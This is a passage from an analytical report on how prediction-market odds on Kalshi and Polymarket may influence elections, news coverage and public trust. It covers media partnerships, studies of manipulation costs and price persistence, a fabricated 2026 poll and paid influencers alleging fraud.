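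LSE's *The problem of feedback loops* (2018) describes another experiment in which opinions were similar whether or not people had seen a poll. On vaccination, people who had revised their idea of what others thought showed some sign of a bandwagon effect. Unkelbach, John and Vogel (2022), in *Jumping on the Bandwagon*, call the findings on the effect mixed. Even where it exists, it can cancel out, because a front-runner may win over some undecided voters while some existing supporters decide they needn't vote.

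Nobody appears to have published an experiment that shows randomly chosen voters a candidate's market odds and then records whether and how they vote, although Rothschild and Malhotra suggested testing market prices in 2014. Many voters may not notice the odds. In Navigator Research's *Navigator Update 4.20.26* (2026), 54% of 1,000 registered voters had heard nothing recently about prediction markets, including 30% of men under 45 and 70% of women 45 and over. Any direct effect on the whole electorate is therefore probably small, unless the odds reach people through somebody else.

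### Conditional reflexivity

Nechepurenko (2026), in *Price as Focal Point*, argues that they do. The paper writes the outcome as

*O* = *f*(*X*, *p*, *ε*),

where *X* stands for ordinary causes such as the economy, *p* is the market price and *ε* is chance. If changing *p* alone leaves *O* the same, the market only forecasts. If *O* changes by more than some minimum amount, the price has become one of the causes. Nechepurenko calls this reflexivity conditional because it depends on whether people see the price, believe it and need to guess what others will do.

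The total reaction is the sum of four audiences' responses, each weighted by that audience's influence on the outcome: elites (including donors and party leaders), the media, voters and traders. If voters have a weight of 0.8 and respond by 1 unit, while donors have a weight of 0.2 and respond by 10, the total is 2.8. Donors account for 2 of that, although voters have four times the weight.

The literature does not clearly support Nechepurenko's view that elites are far more sensitive to published odds than voters are. The paper describes the literature as clear, but the studies it cites, by Rothschild and Malhotra and by Farjam, tested ordinary participants and measured nothing about elites. The view may still be right, since a donor choosing among ten candidates has more use for an estimate of each one's chances than a voter who has already chosen, but it needs other evidence.

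Some of the evidence on donors comes from *The Vicious Cycle* (Feigenbaum and Shelton, 2012), which compares donations to 26 presidential primary candidates between 1996 and 2008 with the candidates' prices on the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small university-run exchange. A 1% rise in a candidate's price went with about 0.36% more in donations. At that rate, a doubling of the price would go with about 28% more (2^0.36 ≈ 1.28). The paper gives 36% because it applies the rate for small changes to a large one. Donations also rose more after a local appearance if the candidate was doing well in the market.

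Feigenbaum and Shelton assume that donations can't affect the price within the same week, because new money takes time to spend. If so, donors were responding to the candidate's prospects, not changing them. But Feigenbaum and Shelton use the price as a stand-in for everything that makes a candidate look viable, including endorsements and press attention. Donors who had never heard of the Iowa market would have produced the same pattern by reading the news.

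They also simulated a race between two equally good candidates and gave one an early lead. The extra donations weren't enough to preserve that lead. This result resembles the gentle bandwagon curve that leads back to a single forecast, rather than the S-shaped curve on which a small early lead decides the race.

Traders provide the clearest example of a quick reaction. On election night in 2018, the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight misread partial counts and briefly gave Republicans a 60% chance of keeping the House. Westwood and colleagues report that Republicans' odds on the betting site PredictIt rose above 50% and yields on US government bonds jumped by 0.02 to 0.04 percentage points. Some traders may have misread the counts themselves, but little else was happening that could explain the jump in yields.

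### The Signal Credibility Index

To predict which price moves will affect behaviour, Nechepurenko proposes a Signal Credibility Index, the product of three numbers:

- Persistence is the variance of 30-minute price changes divided by six times the variance of 5-minute changes. It equals 1 if each move is unrelated to the last. It is higher if moves build on one another and lower if they reverse.
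- Consensus is the gap between buying and selling divided by total trading. If traders buy $800,000 of a contract and sell $200,000, it is 0.6.
- Breadth is 1 minus the sum of the squares of each trader's share of all positions. It is 0 if one trader holds everything and close to 1 if thousands hold a little each.

A move with persistence of 1.2, consensus of 0.6 and breadth of 0.9 would score about 0.65. The paper scores three events from 2024, using Polymarket's contract on a Trump victory.

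| Event | Immediate change | Change after four hours | Estimated index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden–Trump debate | +11.1 points | +2.0 points | 0.15 |
| Attempt on Trump's life | +10.9 points | +10.9 points | 0.68 |
| Biden's withdrawal | −3.9 points | −2.0 points | 0.22 |

Nechepurenko concludes that only the assassination attempt produced a signal strong enough to coordinate elites. The price changes are real measurements, but the index values are rough estimates. Nechepurenko inferred persistence and consensus from another paper's qualitative descriptions and, having no figures for breadth, treated it as the same for all three events. The paper also doesn't measure behaviour, such as whether donors gave more, officials made endorsements or reporters changed their coverage after the assassination attempt, and it gives no value for the threshold above which a signal is supposed to matter.

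Nechepurenko's clearest illustration of how odds reach elites is the rise in Polymarket's odds that Biden would withdraw, from about 19% before the debate to about 50% the next day. The index's low score for the debate comes from a different contract, the one on Trump's victory, whose price fell back. Donors and party leaders wondering whether to abandon Biden would have had more reason to watch the withdrawal odds. They had also seen the debate, so even a perfect index couldn't separate their reaction to the odds from their reaction to Biden's performance. Nechepurenko acknowledges this problem and leaves the size of the effect open.

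One-sided buying raises the index's consensus score, but Nechepurenko notes that it can be a sign of somebody manipulating the price in a thin market. The breadth term is meant to detect this, but it can't if its value is held constant.

### What campaign staff said in 2026

Sean Clegg, an adviser to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, said prediction markets had a growing influence on Democratic strategists, donors and primary voters. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Why polling chaos could create big problems for American politics* (2026), Clegg said polls move the markets, which then influence "strategic voting", meaning votes for whichever acceptable candidate seems able to win.

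Most of the professionals in NOTUS's *Political Operatives Warn Campaigns* dismissed the odds. Eddie Vale, a Democratic consultant, called them "useless" and said traders were just reacting to news and polls. Matthew Bartlett, a Republican strategist, advised campaigns to stay away. Mandy Zhang, who works on Democratic digital campaigns, said staff look at the odds as a "quick pulse check" but don't build strategy around them. Liz Mair, a conservative strategist, agreed that the odds are a poor guide but said that people who should know better were using them in place of polls.

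These views are compatible, because odds can be a bad forecast and still impress donors. Some of the operatives told NOTUS that odds help with fundraising by making a candidate look viable. Mary Peltola, the Democratic Senate candidate in Alaska, advertised Kalshi odds of 57%, and Senate Majority PAC, a Democratic fundraising group, cited the exchange's odds in a fundraising email. Campaigns evidently think donors care about the odds, but neither example shows that citing them raised more money than the same appeal would have raised without them.

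The 2026 primaries also showed that candidates can do well despite long odds. David Crowley had a 3.6% chance on Polymarket on the morning of Wisconsin's Democratic primary for governor, and won. Kalshi gave Abdul El-Sayed a 97% chance the day before Michigan's Senate primary, but he won by less than a point. These results are consistent both with voters ignoring the odds and with some of the favourites' supporters staying at home because of them.

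Rival candidates reacted to the apparent state of the race. Mandela Barnes left the Wisconsin contest two weeks early, saying it was clear who the nominee would be, when polls had Francesca Hong well ahead of Crowley. He could have reached that conclusion from polls alone. In Maine, Governor Janet Mills suspended her Senate campaign after her funding dried up, which The Philadelphia Inquirer attributes to poor polls. Early rankings can have this effect without any market. UCLA Anderson Review describes a study of 22,557 French elections in which early rankings influenced candidates' decisions to continue and voters looking for a winner.

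Kalshi answers its critics by citing a *Washington Post* analysis of 2,000 primary markets, in which candidates with a 75% chance won about 75% of the time. That record is a good defence against the charge that the odds are useless, but it provides little evidence about whether they influence elections, because a forecast that helps bring about its own result can be just as well calibrated.

### Confidence in the count

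Odds can also affect whether voters trust the result. In a 2026 survey by the Partnership for Large Election Jurisdictions, a network of election officials, over a third of likely voters said they would trust a result less if it went against the market odds. Democracy Docket's *Election officials warn of the casino-ification of voting* (2026) reports the figure without the sample size or question wording. People are also poor at predicting their own reactions, and many would presumably be less suspicious if their own candidate were the surprise winner.

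In the June 2026 Los Angeles mayoral primary, market odds favoured the Republican Spencer Pratt to finish second and reach the runoff. Levy (2026) reports in *Midterm elections shaping up as big business for gamblers* that when the count went against him, online influencers pointed to the odds as evidence of cheating. Dean Logan, who runs the county's elections, told a panel covered by Votebeat (2026) that the mismatch between the odds and the count had led people to question normal counting procedures.

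An upset is poor evidence of fraud, even if the market's odds are accurate. If the favourites in fifty races each have an 80% chance of winning, about ten should lose. Someone who mistakes 80% for a certainty, or for a share of the vote, will find all ten losses suspicious.

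## How market prices become news

Few voters trade on Kalshi or Polymarket, so most voters who see a candidate's odds will see them in the news. Since late 2025, several large American news organisations have signed contracts with the exchanges to show these odds. Their editors now help decide which prices reach voters and donors.

### The partnerships

Yahoo Finance was among the first news outlets to publish market odds. It began showing Polymarket's odds in November 2025, according to Axios' *CNN strikes prediction data partnership with Kalshi* (2025). Axios reports that newsrooms sign such deals to find new audiences and earn licensing revenue. Yahoo Finance dropped the odds in April 2026, Tupikova (2026) reported in *Yahoo Finance Ended Its Polymarket Data Hub in April*. Larger deals had followed by then.

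| News organisation | Exchange | Announced | What the audience sees | What is known about the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | Kalshi | December 2, 2025 | Segments called "The Odds" and a ticker | Kalshi reportedly pays CNN |
| CNBC | Kalshi | December 4, 2025 | Articles, on-screen odds and a web page of Kalshi markets | Kalshi reportedly pays CNBC, which also has a minority stake in Kalshi |
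| Dow Jones | Polymarket | January 7, 2026 | Odds and charts in *The Wall Street Journal* and its sister titles | Terms not public |
| Fox | Kalshi | March 17, 2026 | Kalshi forecasts on Fox News and the streaming service Fox One | A "sponsored integration", terms not public |
| CBS News | Kalshi | September 2026 | Odds beside CBS's own polls | Kalshi is a sponsor |

The newsletter platform Substack also has a deal with Polymarket. Columbia Journalism Review's *The Problem with Binding News and Prediction Markets* (2026) notes that who pays whom and for what is largely undisclosed.

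Legum, in *How Kalshi infects the news*, counted at least 115 of these CNN segments, which feature the network's chief data analyst, Harry Enten, between December 2025 and early July 2026. The ticker covers much more than elections. *Odds and Ends* (2026), in Columbia Journalism Review, describes it showing the chances that the United States would take over part of Greenland, that Ariana Grande would have a number-one song and that gasoline would pass $4 a gallon.

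CNBC has had a reporter dedicated to Kalshi stories since April 2026. Legum found 58 articles that did little more than report what Kalshi's traders thought. One repeated the mistaken forecast that Spencer Pratt would reach the Los Angeles runoff.

Dow Jones reporters were already quoting Polymarket before the deal, an executive told TheWrap for its article *Inside Media’s Risky Bet on Explosive Prediction Markets*. The deal gives them easier access to the data, and Dow Jones planned to show odds on company earnings next to Wall Street analysts' estimates.

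### Who tells the audience about the money

CBS has been the most open about its sponsorship by Kalshi. It called Kalshi its sponsor in an announcement quoted in Zhang's *CBS Touts Integration of Kalshi, Their “Prediction Market Sponsor,” Into Election Coverage* (2026), and again in a video description in CBS News' *The hottest midterm races on Kalshi* (2026).

CNN's segments end with a line saying that Kalshi "brought" them to the viewer. Legum objects that this makes Kalshi sound like an ordinary advertiser, although the deal is exclusive and prevents CNN from reporting Polymarket's odds. Kalshi leaves the line out of the clips it posts on X. *Odds and Ends* describes a CNN segment that credited Kalshi for the data without mentioning the partnership, but also a CNN article that disclosed it.

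In its standard notice about Kalshi, CNBC discloses "a commercial relationship that includes customer acquisition and a minority investment". CNBC therefore earns money when its viewers become Kalshi customers, and gains if Kalshi becomes more valuable. Legum found at least 22 CNBC pieces about Kalshi without the notice. CNBC replied that it discloses such relationships when they are "directly relevant to the story".

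That explanation doesn't fit the examples in Popular Information's *Kalshi, CNBC, and CNN respond*. A May story about traders' forecasts of stagflation carried the notice, but a July story about their forecasts of inflation did not. CNBC didn't explain who decides what is relevant. Kalshi argued that "people aren't dumb" and can judge the odds for themselves once they hear the disclosures, but readers of the 22 pieces weren't given those disclosures.

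### The case for showing odds

Odds move faster than polls and can cover questions that pollsters don't ask. CNBC's editor-in-chief, David Cho, told TheWrap that odds are most useful where no comparable data exist, such as on the choice of the next Federal Reserve chair. Traders also lose money if they are wrong, unlike most television pundits. Enten often reminds viewers that traders "put their money where their mouth is".

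Dustin Gouker, who writes a newsletter about the industry, says in Columbia Journalism Review's *Are Prediction Markets Actually Good for Journalism?* (2026) that markets can estimate who will control the House before the parties have chosen their candidates, when polling is very hard. He doesn't expect them to replace polls, because traders rely on polls to set their prices. He also cites two recent wrong forecasts from busy markets. Ken Paxton was the heavy favourite in the Texas Senate primary, but John Cornyn finished ahead. Kalshi's traders expected the economy to add 60,000 jobs in February 2026, but it lost 90,000.

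Kalshi's chief executive, Tarek Mansour, makes the much bigger claim that Kalshi is replacing debate and subjectivity with "markets, accuracy, and truth", as quoted in Popular Information's *The casino-fication of news* (2025). Columbia Journalism Review's *Kalshi’s Tarek Mansour wants to “depolarize the conversation”* (2026) reports that Kalshi's odds did point to the Democratic victory in the November 2026 midterms. The day after the election, Mansour boasted that the crowd had beaten the elites. Nate Silver, the founder of FiveThirtyEight, replied, "Give me a break." Forecasters told LoGiurato (2026), in *Kalshi’s Curious Credit Grab*, that credit for much of the record Kalshi was promoting belonged to other people.

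A broadcast may show a poll and a market price on the same screen. If traders set the price largely by reading polls, the two numbers will often agree, but the price isn't independent confirmation of the poll.

### The case against

Popular Information asks why Kalshi has to pay for coverage if its odds are newsworthy. The data are public and CNN reports polls from firms that don't pay it, so paying makes sense only if it gets Kalshi more coverage. This is a strong argument, although Kalshi may also be paying to keep Polymarket off the air or to win customers. Reporters at Dow Jones had quoted the odds without a contract, so some of the coverage would presumably exist without payment.

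The exchanges also have a legal reason to want news partners. Many American states want to regulate them as gambling businesses, while the exchanges say they are financial markets that only the CFTC can regulate. Sports account for about 80% of Kalshi's trading and politics for about 4%. *The Problem with Binding News and Prediction Markets* argues that the exchanges need visible markets on politics and economics to support their position, and that established publishers lend them credibility.

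Another objection, which Reiss (2026) makes in *We Need to Kick Prediction Market Betting Out of Journalism*, is that odds encourage horse-race coverage, which reports who is ahead instead of what the candidates would do. This objection would apply even if the odds were perfectly accurate and nobody paid for them. His example from outside elections is a *Wall Street Journal* story about a 70% chance that American forces would enter Iran within a month. He says the story gave the odds and a link to Polymarket but no insight into the war. Reiss gives examples but no count, so it is unknown how much other reporting the odds have displaced.

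University researchers cited in *Researchers* (Keys, 2026) warned that the partnerships could further reduce confidence in journalism. The investigative newsroom ProPublica changed its ethics code to cover prediction markets because it feared that readers would assume its journalists were betting on the news (Sorbara, 2026, *Why We Changed Our Code of Ethics to Address Prediction Markets*).

Presenters can also misread a price. On January 7, 2026, Enten and his co-host John Berman discussed a 43% chance that Trump would acquire part of Greenland. Enten called this "very high", though it meant traders thought he probably wouldn't. Berman said it meant that "a lot of people made bets", but a price doesn't show how many people are betting. Legum found that this contract had risen from 30% to 39% between January 3 and 5 on just $24,000 of Yes trades.

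### Which price moves reporters quote

Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket*, examined news coverage after price jumps. They used 173.7 million Polymarket trades from 2024 and 2025, recorded on a public blockchain, and 6,990 English-language articles that mention prediction markets. Using a language model, they found 1,582 sentences that quoted odds and matched 918 of them to a particular market. Two people independently checked 303 of the model's choices. By the first checker's count, about 99% of the sentences did quote odds and 98% of the market matches were correct. This check is little help in estimating how many sentences the model missed.

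A jump, or "dislocation", is a move of at least five percentage points during a burst of one-sided trading. The burst has to be in the top tenth for that market over the previous 30 days. Ibrahim and Zaki found 44,976 jumps, excluding the last 48 hours before a market's result, when prices naturally head toward 0 or 100%.

The number of articles quoting a market mostly depends on how much news there is about its subject, so the study measured the citation rate, which is the share of articles mentioning betting on the subject that quote the market's odds. Suppose 20 articles mention betting on a Senate race in an ordinary week, and 3 of them (15%) quote the odds. After the odds jump, there are 40 such articles, and 8 of them (20%) quote the odds. The number of quotations has nearly tripled, but the citation rate has risen by only a third.

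In the three days after a price jump, a market's citation rate was on average 33% higher than in the same market's ordinary weeks. To test whether chance could explain this, the researchers shuffled the labels on the weeks 1,000 times, swapping them only within the same topic and calendar week. The shuffled data almost never showed a difference that large.

The citation rate roughly doubled in sports, and rose by 46% in politics, 42% in finance and 8% in cryptocurrency. All four results passed the test that Ibrahim and Zaki had set for confirming their 2024 findings in 2025, though the 2025 increase for cryptocurrency was only about 2%. The results for culture, weather and technology failed the test. Reporters already cover product launches directly, which may be why they have little use for odds on them.

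### When the news moves both

These results don't show that price jumps cause reporters to quote the odds, because the same event can move the price and produce the articles. After American forces captured Venezuela's president on January 3, 2026, Kalshi's odds that the United States would buy part of Greenland rose from 12% to 36%, and journalists had a new reason to write about Trump's desire to acquire the island. Traders and journalists could both have been reacting to the raid, even if no journalist cared that the price had jumped.

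Ibrahim and Zaki compared 242 markets that jumped with similar markets that didn't, on the same topic and in the same week. The markets that jumped had more citations, so a general surge in election news can't explain the whole result. But news about one candidate could still explain some of it, because a scandal that hurts a candidate would move that candidate's price more than the others' and also produce more articles about that candidate.

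Among 630 jumps followed by a citation, 74% of the first citations came after the jump. Most of the rest came on the same day and could have preceded it. Without the same-day citations, the increase was still 27%. The timing makes it less likely that the articles moved the prices, but the same event could have caused both, since traders can react to a court ruling in seconds and a newspaper may take until the next day.

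A better test would change the displayed price while the underlying news stayed the same, for example by randomising which odds editors see. An exchange or a newsroom would have to agree to that. Ibrahim and Zaki suggest that the starting dates of the partnerships could be a substitute once enough data exist.

### The cost of a quoted move

A market's prominence, measured by how much money had already changed hands in it, mattered most to whether it was cited after a price jump. A market one standard deviation more prominent was about 1.8 times as likely to be cited, compared with about 1.2 times for a move one standard deviation larger. The cost of moving the market also mattered more than the size of the move, contrary to what Ibrahim and Zaki had expected.

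This affects what a manipulator could achieve. Small markets are cheap to move, but reporters seldom quote them. To weigh the two against each other, Ibrahim and Zaki define "epistemic leverage" as

cost of a five-point move ÷ share of such moves that the news cites within seven days.

Suppose moving a small market by five points costs $8,000, and news outlets cite 1% of such moves. A trader would need 100 moves on average to get one citation, costing $800,000 in total. If moving a larger market by the same amount costs $80,000 and outlets cite 10% of those moves, the trader would need ten moves on average, which would also cost $800,000.

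They estimated the cost of moving the price from ordinary trading. If $10,000 of net buying usually goes with a two-point rise, a five-point rise takes about $25,000. They then divided the jumps into five equal groups by the number of earlier trades in the contract.

| Group | Typical cost of a five-point move | Share cited within seven days | Cost per citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest trades | $5,171 | 0.55% | $933,000 |
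| Second | $7,824 | 1.02% | $770,000 |
| Third | $16,573 | 1.66% | $997,000 |
| Fourth | $25,947 | 3.88% | $669,000 |
| Most trades | $56,927 | 6.93% | $822,000 |

The ratio stays between about $0.7 million and $1.0 million because the cost and the citation rate rise by similar factors, 11 and 12.5. It makes sense that both rise, since a busy market can absorb a larger order and reporters prefer to quote busy markets. But they need not rise at the same pace, and this pattern is based on only five groups. The ratio varies far more by subject, from $5.58 million per citation in sports to $455,000 in politics and $293,000 in culture.

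The real cost of buying a news story could be lower or higher than these figures. A manipulator who spends $57,000 on contracts can sell them later, perhaps at a loss, so the cost may be much lower. But many of the jumps in the data probably followed real news. If a trader moved a price when nothing had happened, reporters might be less likely to mention it, and each citation would cost more.

The estimates also leave out the markets that matter most to a national audience. They cover only contracts with 1,000 to 50,000 trades, and the busiest election contracts have far more. Within that range, Ibrahim and Zaki could detect a clear effect of trading on price in just 43% of contracts.

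The partnerships may also have changed the balance. The study covers written articles, not television, and its data end in December 2025, the month the CNN and CNBC deals began. A CNN ticker that shows dozens of contracts could publicize small markets that few reporters would have covered. For example, the Greenland contract rose nine points on $24,000 of trades and was on CNN two days later, although real news may well have caused that rise.

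Ibrahim and Zaki conclude that the main risk lies with prominent markets and wealthy manipulators, since campaigns and governments often spend more than a million dollars on less credible forms of publicity. They recommend that journalists treat odds like a quotation from a source and report the exchange, the contract's wording, the time and the recent trading volume. Reporting the volume would have shown Enten's viewers how little money was behind the Greenland price.

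### How long a false price lasts

A manipulated price can mislead an audience only if it lasts until somebody quotes it. Robin Hanson and Ryan Oprea argued in *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy* (2009) that other traders have a strong incentive to correct it. Suppose an event has a 60% chance and a manipulator pushes the price to 70 cents. Anyone who knows the true chance can buy No contracts for 30 cents that are worth 40 cents on average, for an expected profit of 10 cents each at the manipulator's expense. The prospect of such profits encourages people to study the question, which may make the market more accurate than it would have been without the manipulator.

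The argument requires some traders to know that the price is wrong and to have enough money to correct it. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, tested how well this works on Manifold, a site where people bet with a currency they could at the time convert into charitable donations. They randomly assigned 817 markets to three groups. They bought Yes in the first group until the price rose five points, bought No in the second until it fell five points, and left the third alone.

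The gap between the first two groups was therefore about 10 points at the start. It was 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days, by which time other traders had undone less than half of the manipulation.

Rasooly and Rozzi offer two explanations for why traders may not fully reverse a jump in price. Traders who dislike risk stop betting before they have pushed the price all the way back. In a simulation with 11 such traders, a price that had jumped from 50% to 55% lost only about 40% of the increase. Traders may also learn from the price itself. Someone who thought the chance was 50% may see a price of 55% and suppose that the buyer knew something. If every trader took the market price as their own estimate, nobody would correct it.

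Manifold's prices recovered more in markets with more traders. A week after the bets, prices had reversed 33% of the original shift in markets with an above-median number of traders, and 17% in the others. They had reversed 47% on questions that also appeared on the forecasting site Metaculus, where traders could find another forecast, and 23% on the rest, though that difference was only marginally significant.

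The experiment is good evidence that small markets don't reliably correct themselves, but weaker evidence about larger ones, such as a Senate race on Polymarket. The average market had 27 traders, and Rasooly and Rozzi left out any market that would have cost more than about $2 to move. They repeated the experiment in 110 markets where traders could win real money, spending an average of $15.72 per bet. Over six days, prices again moved only part of the way back to their earlier levels.

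Nobody has run such an experiment on the largest exchanges. More traders should correct a price faster, but Rasooly and Rozzi point out that undoing a very large bet is expensive and that other traders may take it as a sign of good information. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026) simulated an election market with one very rich, biased trader. The price moved away from the truth in proportion to that trader's share of the money in the market, and eventually recovered. Recovery took longer when the other traders followed the price or were slow to change their minds.

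Hanson and Oprea may be right about accuracy in the long run, but a false price that lasts one afternoon can still appear on the evening news. An article that quotes it will stay online after the price has recovered.

### How few people set the odds

If traders correct mistakes quickly, identical contracts should cost about the same everywhere. When Yes costs 60 cents on one exchange and No costs 36 cents on another, anyone can buy both for 96 cents and collect $1 whatever happens. Yet Clinton and Huang (2025), who studied $2.4 billion of trading on the 2024 presidential election, found that prices differed between exchanges and didn't always move together. Ibrahim and Zaki cite this study among those that find election markets useful as forecasts but inefficient. A news network with an exclusive deal with one exchange will show its viewers only that exchange's price.

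The betting is also highly concentrated. *A Handful of Bettors Are Setting the Odds on the 2026 Midterms* (2026), an analysis by the advocacy group Anti-Corruption Data Collective, found that 1% of the digital wallets used for Polymarket's congressional markets, or about 400 of 39,820, accounted for 68% of the trading volume up to August 10. Ten wallets accounted for 17%.

The group's summary overstates these wallets' influence by saying they "control" the betting. Volume counts every purchase and sale, so a program that trades the same contracts all day can produce a lot of it while holding very little. But one person can have several wallets, so the 68% may come from fewer people than wallets.

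Four out of five of the Polymarket markets had fewer than 100 wallets, and only ten had reached 1,000, roughly the number of people in a typical poll. A hundred well-informed traders could still forecast a race better than a thousand randomly chosen voters. The greater danger is that a single trader can move the price. Across the three platforms the group examined, 87% of the markets had either less than $10,000 in bets or very few traders.

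## Content made to move a price or settle a bet

A trader can raise the price in a quiet market just by buying, but then owns contracts bought at an inflated price and loses money when the price falls back. A trader usually makes more by buying first and then either publishing something that makes other people buy or making sure the bet pays out.

Anyone attempting this has three options:

- Shifting the price: publishing something that changes what traders believe about an event.
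- Doing the thing that people have bet on, such as saying a listed word.
- Altering the record that the exchange uses to decide who won, whatever really happened.

One scheme can both move a price and settle a bet. George Santos's posts about his suit shifted the price of the contract on whether he would attend the State of the Union, and he also decided whether to attend. People also do these things for reasons other than money. For example, a mayor may share a favourable poll simply because it is good news.

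### What there is to gain

Suppose someone pays $2,000 for 10,000 Yes contracts at 20 cents each. If a false report lifts the price to 25 cents and the buyer sells them all at that price, the profit is $500. If the buyer can make the event happen, or get it recorded as having happened, each contract pays $1 and the profit is $8,000.

Both ways of profiting depend on other people's willingness to trade. A large order in a quiet market soon uses up the cheap offers, so the later contracts cost more. Someone who has settled the bet can wait for the exchange to pay, but someone who has only shifted the price must sell before the truth comes out, and selling pushes the price back down.

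| Act | Who can do it | What it costs | What limits the gain | Who loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifting the price | Anyone whose claims traders believe | A post or a website, and the risk of exposure | The size of the move, and the need to sell before it reverses | Traders who buy at the false price, and readers who believe the claim |
| Doing the thing | The few people who control the event | Almost nothing for a word, a great deal for a resignation | The money that others have bet against it | Those traders, and anyone the act itself affects |
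| Altering the record | Whoever edits the record, or can bribe or threaten its editor | Possibly a job, a reputation or a criminal charge | The money bet on the other side, and the chance that the exchange checks elsewhere | Traders who were right, and everyone who relies on the record |

### An invented poll

In August 2026, an unknown firm called Median Strategies posted three election polls online. One put Los Angeles Mayor Karen Bass about 12 points ahead of City Councilmember Nithya Raman in the November runoff. Bass wrote on social media that it showed her campaign was "gaining momentum". A few days later, the firm admitted that it had made the results up (Peoples, Thomson-Deveaux and Sweet, 2026, *What to know about the fake election poll numbers*).

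Median put little care into the fake. It didn't say who ran the firm and ignored questions, so *The New York Times* and the polling site FiftyPlusOne left its results out of their databases. Mary Radcliffe, FiftyPlusOne's head of research, said the firm might have fooled her if it had invented plausible answers. The *California Post* reported the Los Angeles poll as real, and Bass's campaign later defended its own post by saying that several news outlets had covered the numbers.

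On Kalshi, the price of a contract on a Bass victory rose from about 63 to about 65 cents within fifteen minutes. On Polymarket, roughly twenty accounts traded thousands of contracts in Bass's favour six minutes after the news appeared on social media. This activity was unusual, since the typical trade in the previous week had been under $10. Peoples and colleagues don't make clear whether the traders were reacting to the firm's post or to the mayor's.

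The other two polls, on the Wisconsin and Nevada governor's races, drew little reaction and had no visible effect on prices. In Wisconsin, Median put Francesca Hong 23 points ahead of David Crowley in the Democratic primary. Axios' *Synthetic everything is warping America* notes that this matched a general belief that Hong was the clear favourite. A fake poll can't move the price much if it agrees with what traders already think.

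David Dayen, the executive editor of *The American Prospect*, followed the Los Angeles prices for longer. On Polymarket, the Bass contract was at 61 cents the day before the poll and peaked at 70 cents on August 17, just before the *Los Angeles Times* exposed the hoax. Other news may have caused some of that rise. A buyer who spent $6,100 on 10,000 contracts at 61 cents, and managed to sell them all at the peak, would have made $900. The two-cent rise on Kalshi would have earned only $200 on the same number of contracts.

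Dayen compares the affair to a "pump-and-dump" scheme, in which a promoter buys a little-traded share, spreads false good news about it and sells to people who believe the news. He argues that there is "literally no other motivation" for inventing polls than to game a prediction market, but people also invent things for attention or to make a point. Dayen found it hard to identify a large purchase of Bass contracts followed by a sale. His fallback argument, that the poll may have been a demonstration for future fraudsters, would be hard to disprove whatever the trading records showed.

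*The Guardian* identified the man behind Median as Rahil Prakash, a 21-year-old recent graduate. He called the polls "a short-term social experiment" in how unverified numbers spread, and denied that anyone involved had bet on the races. Michigan Public's *What a fake poll reveals about worries around prediction markets* reports that Kalshi found no such bets in his account, and that he doesn't appear to have a Polymarket account. Polymarket's overseas platform allows anonymous trading, so these checks can't rule out a bet, but on the evidence so far, Prakash's denial is more believable than Dayen's accusation.

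Kalshi presented the episode as a success. Its spokesman, Jack Such, called election markets "a filter for misinformation" because traders who act on bad information lose money. He said the markets had "barely reacted". A real 12-point lead would probably have raised Bass's price by more than two cents, so traders seem to have either doubted the poll or not noticed it.

Kalshi also cited its own study of a trader who put more than $1 million on Spencer Pratt in the Los Angeles primary and moved the odds for only nine seconds. But this is one case in a busy market, and in the Manifold experiment manipulated prices were still far from their old levels after two months. A false poll may also be harder to correct than a large purchase, because traders who believe the poll have a reason to leave the price where it is. They have good reason to bet the price back down after a million-dollar purchase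 if nothing else has happened.

### Paid to post the odds

The exchanges pay people to publish their prices. When the count in the June 2026 Los Angeles primary began to move against Spencer Pratt, some influencers in paid partnerships with Kalshi or Polymarket called his falling odds a sign of cheating. LAist's *Kalshi and Polymarket crack down on paid influencers claiming election fraud* (2026) gives examples. Mila Joy, who has half a million followers on X, reshared a Polymarket graph of the odds and wrote that officials were "counting votes until SPENCER LOSES". David Freeman, who posts as Gunther Eagleman, shared a Kalshi post and asked whether California was cheating.

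Pratt's odds fell because the count was showing that the traders had been wrong. They had favoured him when the largest polls had him third. California also counts many postal ballots late, and late ballots tend to favour Democrats.

These influencers don't appear to have been trying to move a price. Two former employees said the exchanges had offered creators up to $500 a post, and a post can attract attention whether or not its odds are accurate. Emerson Brooking, a disinformation researcher at the Atlantic Council, pointed out that an influencer whose favoured market turns out wrong is better off alleging fraud than admitting the sponsor's odds were wrong. The influencers' followers wanted Pratt to win and the sponsor wanted people to look at its markets, so a story about a stolen election suited both until reporters asked about it.

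According to a former employee, Kalshi mostly left its paid creators alone before June. After NPR asked about particular posts, Kalshi told the creators to take them down. It now forbids paid creators from questioning the integrity of an election or undermining an official decision about one. Taken literally, this rule would also stop a creator from reporting a genuine irregularity, but a company can reasonably decide not to sponsor such posts.

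Polymarket's response was weaker. It has no specific rule on elections, but says denying a result would break its general ban on false information. It reminded its creators of the guidelines without asking them to delete anything, and the "paid partnership" label disappeared from posts by two of them. If a post stays up without the label, readers can no longer see its link to Polymarket or that it began as an advertisement. Joy's post still carried the label when LAist published its article.

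US rules adopted in 2024 make it illegal to hide that a post is sponsored, but by June the Trump administration had not announced any enforcement. On December 3, 2026, the CFTC proposed new limits on exchanges' marketing and incentive programs. The proposal is open for public comment for 60 days, according to CoinLab's *CFTC proposes new retail investor protections rule* (2026).

### The Coinbase call

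Brian Armstrong could settle bets on the Coinbase call by saying the terms people had bet on, without persuading traders of anything. He said on the call that following the odds had left him "a little distracted", and that he was adding five terms "to make sure we get those in before the end of the call". According to nexteventhorizon, in *The Closing Bell*, both Kalshi and Polymarket had contracts on the call, and Armstrong missed some of the terms.

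The $84,000 covers the betting on the whole call, so traders who had bet on those words can't have gained all of it from his list. Some of the bets would have had the same result without him, because "Bitcoin" is very likely to come up on a cryptocurrency company's earnings call.

Fortune (2025) reported that the list started a discussion among cryptocurrency enthusiasts on Twitter, where one user asked, "Is market manipulation funny?" There is a good case that this was a harmless joke. DL News puts Coinbase's value at $90 billion, about a million times the sum at stake. Armstrong announced what he was doing, and these accounts don't mention him betting on it. People who bet on what a stranger will say also know that the stranger can say anything.

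But some traders did lose money on a reasonable forecast. One who had studied years of Coinbase calls and correctly judged that "Web3" wouldn't come up in the normal course of business lost because the speaker read the word from a list. The joke would have sounded the same to listeners if a friend of the speaker had bought the contracts beforehand. If "Web3" had been at 10 cents, a friend with $500 could have bought 5,000 contracts and collected $5,000.

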